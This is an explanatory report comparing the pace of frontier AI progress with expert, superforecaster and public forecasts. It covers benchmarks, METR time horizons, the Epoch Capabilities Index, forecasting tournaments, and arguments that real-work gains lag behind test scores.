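# How fast frontier AI has advanced against expert forecasts, and why competing developers keep releasing

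## How AI progress is measured and how forecasts of it are scored

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the few companies that train them are called frontier developers. Since about 2021, these models have passed many tests years before surveyed experts and practised forecasters expected, but some changes to real work and the economy have not happened as soon as predicted. Meanwhile, the developers have kept releasing stronger models, arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms and that rivals would continue without them.

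*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that looked too low within weeks. In mid-January 2026, the best model on record succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expected that figure to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the rise she had expected for the whole year, with ten months left.

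This report covers pace and competition together because a developer that expects rivals to catch up within months has a reason to release sooner, and each release raises the standard the others must beat. Unexpectedly fast progress also leaves less time to test models and build safeguards before the next ones arrive.

The three leading developers are American companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. In mid-November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the firm's own index, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. All three models came out between 9 and 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen4-Max in the same period. Meta and Elon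 Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of tasks solved. It works well while models get some tasks right and others wrong. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no common scale for plotting a long-term trend.

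OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model launched in September 2026, that the model saturated two tests designed to stay difficult as AI improved. It reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar abstract environments.

That second figure depends heavily on the harness, the software that feeds a model its task and carries out its actions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored its 99.9% with a harness adapted to the provider, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. A forecast of 80% would have been too low by the first score and too high by the second.

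A percentage point on a benchmark also doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so a "big leap" or a "small increment" may reflect the test more than the model. Benchmark makers also favour tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify and developers can therefore train models by automatic reward. Progress in other areas may not have sped up in the same way.

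### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that avoids saturation by expressing a model's ability as a length of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long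 ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of length counts as one equal step. In symbols, with t for the length of the task and h for the 50% horizon:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success p is one half. β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and a sixteenth when β is 0.5. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour and its 50% horizon at 14 hours, slightly above Cotra's figure.

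On this scale, GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds, and an early GPT-4 managed tasks of about five minutes. The 2025 paper found that task length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger task set and found the same doubling time for the whole period, but a shorter one of about 131 days for models since 2023.

A model's time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model can run unattended, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code. The even odds of success at that length are an average, and the odds on individual tasks vary. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours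 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tests leave out most everyday work. Their tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and don't involve dealing with other people. The 2025 paper scored the tasks for "messiness" out of 16. According to Second Thoughts, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR's staff expect horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone succeeded on 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take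 a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the test-based horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for AI systems than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The METR graph is still widely used. *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by Transformer, cites a forecasting group that considers the graph the best benchmark available for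 extrapolating to very capable AI.

By 2026 saturation had become a problem even for the measure that was meant to avoid it. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Because the suite has few long tasks that models still fail, estimates become very imprecise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval (the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time) of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

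Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has still extended its tests since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks are far longer and include more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but judgement lagged. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff assessed them and found none useful.

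### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI addresses saturation another way, by combining results from many benchmarks, 37 by Todd's count, into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch plots the percentage a model is expected to achieve against its ECI. A benchmark with a steep curve will saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range. Because the benchmarks share one scale, models released years apart can be compared even if no single benchmark could challenge both.

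The ECI score has no natural unit and comes with a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. If the intervals for these scores are similarly wide, a two-point lead is not secure.

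A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by subject. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The overall score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version of the index (AECI), and Todd reports that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on that version, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's scale. A commenter on his post objected that both readings came from Anthropic's data.

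Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Where forecasts come from

In surveys, many AI researchers answer the same questions, and the reported result is usually the median forecast, the middle answer when all are ranked. (One person's median forecast is the value they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as not.) Surveys draw on knowledge of the field, but few respondents practise forecasting, and the wording of a question can change the answers. Smaller panels include both experts and superforecasters, people selected for a strong measured record of predicting events, usually geopolitical ones. Superforecasters are practised at estimating probabilities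 but often know less about the technology.

Anyone can make forecasts on open platforms and revise them at any time. In Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, users bet play money on ranges of scores. At one point, traders put 28% on a top score of 170–175, 26% on 175–180 and 18% on 165–170. The median fell in the 170–175 band, and the range from 165 to 185 had a little over 80%. Because the ranges and probabilities are explicit, a reader can score the forecast without having to interpret it.

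Written scenarios are harder to score because each follows one path among many. A judge has to pick out the dated, numerical claims and ask how likely the writers thought each one was. For example, *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives a timeline in which AI systems speed up their own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, recently said he expects this "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all.

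Statements by company heads are often even harder to score. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on it as the moment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as humans do. The full remark, as quoted by Live Science, contains neither a test nor a probability, and Brockman was promoting his company's product when he made it.

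### Scoring a forecast

Suppose that in January the best model solves 20% of a benchmark. A forecaster predicts 50% for 31 December, with an 80% interval from 40% to 65%, meaning she thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will fall in that range. The best model reaches 50% on 31 August and 70% on 31 December.

| What the judge checks | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% on 31 December | 70% | 20 points too low |
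| Time | 50% reached on 31 December | Reached on 31 August | Event came four months early |
| Interval | 40% to 65% | 70% | Outside, on the high side |

If the December score had been 60%, her median would still have been ten points too low, but the result would have fallen inside her interval, so she could fairly say she had allowed for it.

A forecast's error can be measured in level or in time, and the same miss can look larger on one measure than on the other. For a quantity that doubles, such as the time horizon, a ratio is a better measure of error than a difference. If the forecast was 24 hours and the outcome was 48, the forecast was off by one doubling. That is an error of seven months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or four months if it doubles every four. Percentage scores hide part of the error near the top of the scale, because a forecast of 90% can be at most ten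 points too low.

A good scoring method rewards narrow ranges as well as correct ones, because a forecaster who says "between one hour and a thousand" will rarely miss. Cotra's range for the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours, from her 20th to her 80th percentile. That is a 60% interval, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss such a range 40% of the time. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contained all of Cotra's range. If that had been the December reading, nobody could have said for certain whether the true value fell within her range.

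A single miss therefore proves little, but the direction of many misses is more informative. If forecasters place their medians well, outcomes should fall above and below them about equally often, and ten independent outcomes would all land above only about one time in a thousand. But AI forecasts are seldom independent. One strong new model can beat expectations on ten benchmarks in the same week, which is closer to one miss than to ten. A run of misses is better evidence when the forecasts were made by different people, in different years and about different kinds of task, and when the questions were chosen before the answers were known.

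## The view that almost everyone underestimated AI progress

Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. By his account, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only the heads of AI companies expected too much, and only slightly. Todd says he underestimated progress too. His March 2025 article gave AGI by 2030 a significant chance, and many readers dismissed it as company hype. In October 2026, he judged that about three of the article's informal predictions for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow.

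The case is strong because it draws on several groups and tests. Between 2021 and 2026, paid forecasters, academics, industry staff and members of the public made numerical predictions about AI results in mathematics, programming, biology and revenue. Most results were higher or came sooner than predicted.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters based on how accurate their probabilities are. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%.

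*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The central forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until June 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model achieved the record score and happened to come out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, most of the forecasters' error for 2022 would have disappeared, but their date for passing 50% would still have been about three years too late.

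On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the predicted distributions. On the two computer-vision benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than expected for video and somewhat slower for recognizing images that had been deliberately tampered with.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have rescued his MMLU forecast, but he didn't think it would have rescued his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate prediction with no such limit. The MATH score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

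Some forecasts were more accurate a year later. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scores the predictions he registered in July 2022, soon after the first surprise. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, an open forecasting site, did about as well as he did or slightly better, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Informed people could therefore forecast these tests a year ahead, at least once they had seen one large jump.

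### The 2022 tournament and the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Four of these questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests. Experts had given a 21.4% chance to the score AI reached on MATH, 25% to its score on MMLU and 43.5% to its score on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups were further off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

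If these percentages are the chances of results at least that good, and if the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500. The outcomes were not independent, so the true odds were much less extreme, but the superforecasters' errors are still hard to attribute to luck.

Some participants had been following Steinhardt's contest, and one cited its first MATH result and wrote, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Others had missed the news. In the opening round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored above 50%.

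The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

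Experts and forecasters similarly underestimated AI progress in biology. In a study described by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated when AI would cross a set threshold on a test of virology troubleshooting, or working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Most expected this no earlier than 2030, but AI crossed the threshold in early 2025. This matters for policy because the same skill could help someone make a dangerous virus, though answering questions about failed experiments is not the same as carrying out an experiment.

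### The LEAP panel, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a fixed panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier developers and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and draws much of his evidence from it.

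The first three tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark contain problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected it to reach 90%. OpenAI reported 40.3% for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model in December 2025, which was already above the 32% Todd had forecast for the end of 2026. Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%. He calls that more than three years early, which fits the experts' forecast of 75% but not his own 2030 forecast of 97%.

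**LiveCodeBench Pro** uses programming contest problems, divided by difficulty. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives a different result, 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

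Scores on this benchmark depend on how difficult the problems are and which contests they come from. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reported that when the benchmark appeared in June 2025, the best models without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Todd's 53% matches that medium score, but not its date. It would also match eight correct answers on the hard set, which has 15 problems according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. In that case, a later model had beaten GPT-5.2, which solved five. It is unclear from Todd's text which explanation is right.

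The top score appears much lower on another set of problems. Wizwand's aggregator page *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1* lists results on problems from the first quarter of 2025, and its top row shows 96.6, 75 and 5.9. The columns have no labels, but if they run from easy to hard, the best listed system solved fewer than 6% of the hard problems.

The 33% figure is the safest to use, because the institute wrote the question and has said that it will resolve at 33% or higher. On that figure, AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost five years early. However, the sample has only 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. According to the same commenter, four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved.

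Todd writes that most people expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it had done so by April. The original medians, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The early Claude Mythos Preview that METR added to its chart on 8 May had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was above the public's median but below the other two. The experts had expected the horizon to grow by about 1.2 doublings in eight months, and nearly nine-tenths of that growth came within three weeks. The question stays open until 31 December. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours.

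**Use at work.** Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey may have caused part of that miss. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP told its panel AI assisted with 2% of working hours in November 2024, but the economists behind that number later revised it to about 4.1%. If Todd's figures belong to the same series, the panel expected the share to double, but it grew by about two-fifths from the revised figure.

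According to Todd, superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it was already at $100 billion in July. These figures are annualised, which means they scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Todd's own forecast may have been too high, since his median for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

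An earlier survey by the AI Digest missed revenue by more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses its 421 responses. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that with an up-to-date figure, even respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

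In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. In 2026 the institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which works with many superforecasters, disagrees. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that superforecasters still lead the overall table and are almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions taken from prediction markets. It is too early to conclude that the 2028 forecast underestimated AI progress.

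### Unsolved problems in mathematics

For about a decade, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The paper on its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), noted that respondents expected many milestones within ten years, so later results would show how reliable their forecasts were. The median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2061 in that survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Neither forecast can be checked yet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) questions whether the shift reflects new evidence or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2047 date fits that habit, since it was 24 years away at the time of the survey, but the 2061 date was more than 40 years away when the 2017 paper came out.

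It may be possible to check one forecast much sooner. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven such problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. According to Todd, the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

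Nine months later, the LEAP experts were much more optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those forecasts imply that the chance reaches 50% in the 2030s, well before 2054. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since the LEAP question also counted substantial help, but the two groups of experts were still many years apart on similar questions.

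Panellists who gave high probabilities mentioned Olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores. Others thought such tests were weak evidence of research ability. One mathematician wrote that gifted pupils solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd also expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas, and gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

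In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds, the median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. Todd says AI "seems" to have solved it and that formal validation could take several years. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and the only award so far came more than seven years after publication.

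Todd also writes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, but the Economist headline he links to presents this as OpenAI's claim. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many of the papers included proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. This check catches errors in the reasoning, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

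Outsiders have checked the benchmark results more thoroughly, because the answers are known in advance. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 in Epoch AI's own run. The model solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so prior access doesn't explain that score.

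Forecasters still underestimated progress after that record of 31%. In February 2026, play-money traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and a copy of the market from May shows the same 4%. GPT-6 Astra's reported score of 98% came in September. The traders knew the recent scores and were forecasting only months ahead, so the difficulty of long-range forecasting doesn't explain their error.

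### The main cases compared

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Central forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | 11 points too low |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened | Both groups thought it very unlikely |
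| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Major open mathematical problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | About 28 years too late, if the proof holds |
| Biosecurity experts and forecasters, study of 2025 | Virology troubleshooting threshold | 2030 or later for most | Early 2025 | About five years too late, or more |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
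| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, by 2030 | 75% | 94% in September 2026 | Passed more than three years early |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% soon after the survey | Reached almost five years early |
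| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May | Still open |

### Who came closest

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from the experts. Steinhardt also ranked the experts above the superforecasters in 2023, with Metaculus and himself ahead of both groups and Hypermind last. But across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

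The superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI, and it has since shrunk. In spring 2026, their median forecast on the time-horizon question was slightly higher than the experts'. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

The public's forecasts have usually lagged furthest behind AI progress. In a comparison sample for the tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the level of the tournament's third percentile. On the LEAP panel, the public did not expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success until 2037. When the institute repeated a question about AI's importance to society after nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimates most and the public had hardly changed theirs.

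Company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average LEAP expert gave the panel's "rapid" scenario for 2030 only a 23% chance. The average expert gave 28% to a scenario in which AI stayed close to its 2025 abilities, which already looks hard to defend. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

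One statement about the Millennium problems fits that rule fairly well. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, within a year or a year and a half. The panel's report later identified it as Navier–Stokes. The claimed solution came 20 months after his statement, but from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with a July 2025 prediction of the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". But company leaders have products to sell and make many predictions, so a few correct ones don't show that they forecast well.

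Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay in August 2021 predicting the world of 2026, and he didn't underestimate AI by much. Collier (2026) goes through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He foresaw training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, a shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and AI assistants in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions. He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda and an early end to the chip shortage. The scenario is hard to score, but it shows that someone could see the direction of progress before ChatGPT existed.

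### How often the outcome beat the forecast

The outcome was above the central forecast on 12 of 15 questions, or 80%. The 15 are Steinhardt's four benchmarks for June 2022, the four AI results that the institute highlights from its tournament, and the seven numerical questions in the AI Digest survey. This count uses whole sets of questions because people may remember the Olympiad and Navier–Stokes and forget the forecasts that were right or too high.

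The AI Digest questions are the most useful here, because Epoch AI lists every one of them with its result. AI beat the median forecast by 20 points on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and by about 13 on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. It narrowly beat the median on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, and revenue was almost double the forecast. Forecasts were too high on two questions. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where the best model scored 80.9%, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but about 0.6% did. If the FrontierMath and RE-Bench forecasts count as accurate, the overall count of forecasts that were too low falls from 12 of 15 to 10, with two accurate and three too high.

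A fair coin would land heads 12 or more times in 15 tosses less than 2% of the time. But the 15 questions overlap, since MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament. The institute's summary also omits whether forecasters underestimated or overestimated progress on the tournament's other AI indicators, so the four it highlights may be the more surprising ones.

Across all 38 tournament questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple prediction of no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow trends. Forecasters therefore did not generally expect too little change, which makes the direction of their errors on AI more informative.

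Todd's scoring is also biased because he did it before many of the deadlines. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. An early count will thus overstate how often forecasts were too low, and some of the LEAP questions that are still open may end below their median forecasts. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, since all its questions closed at the end of 2025.

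The survey also counts against the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on a third and too low on the other two. People who already expected fast progress were much less surprised by 2025 test scores than the tournament's participants had been by earlier results. Their forecast of how much customers would pay for AI was still off by almost half.

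## The view that progress in real work is slower than forecasts and tests suggest

People in the AI industry have predicted both that AI will get much better very fast and that it will transform the world. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the first prediction has clearly come true, so he is all the more puzzled that he can't see the growth, job losses or upheaval in daily life that the second implies. Many sceptics of AI's practical progress start from this gap between AI's improvement and its effects. They accept that models have beaten most forecasts on tests, but argue that tests overstate what models can do in a real job and that progress is already behind the boldest forecasts.

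### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology writer who was early to predict the boom in solar power and batteries, has made the most detailed case for this view. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares test-based time horizons with records of what AI agents did for researchers at OpenAI and Google.

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents throughout the day. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded in each session, then grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

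The company's November report revised the method and covered March to October, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Besides the doubling of success on two-to-four-hour tasks, it shows success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rising from 13% to 35%. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covered only one period.

Naam uses these data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

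Naam then works out the time horizons that the benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by more than 100 times. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a machine can mark.

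A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so exponential growth could close it within a few years. But Naam estimates that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

That finding and the doubling of success rates on some tasks can both be true, though they seem hard to reconcile. The table applies METR's curve to OpenAI's two length bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Each horizon is a rough estimate because it rests on two data points.

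| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

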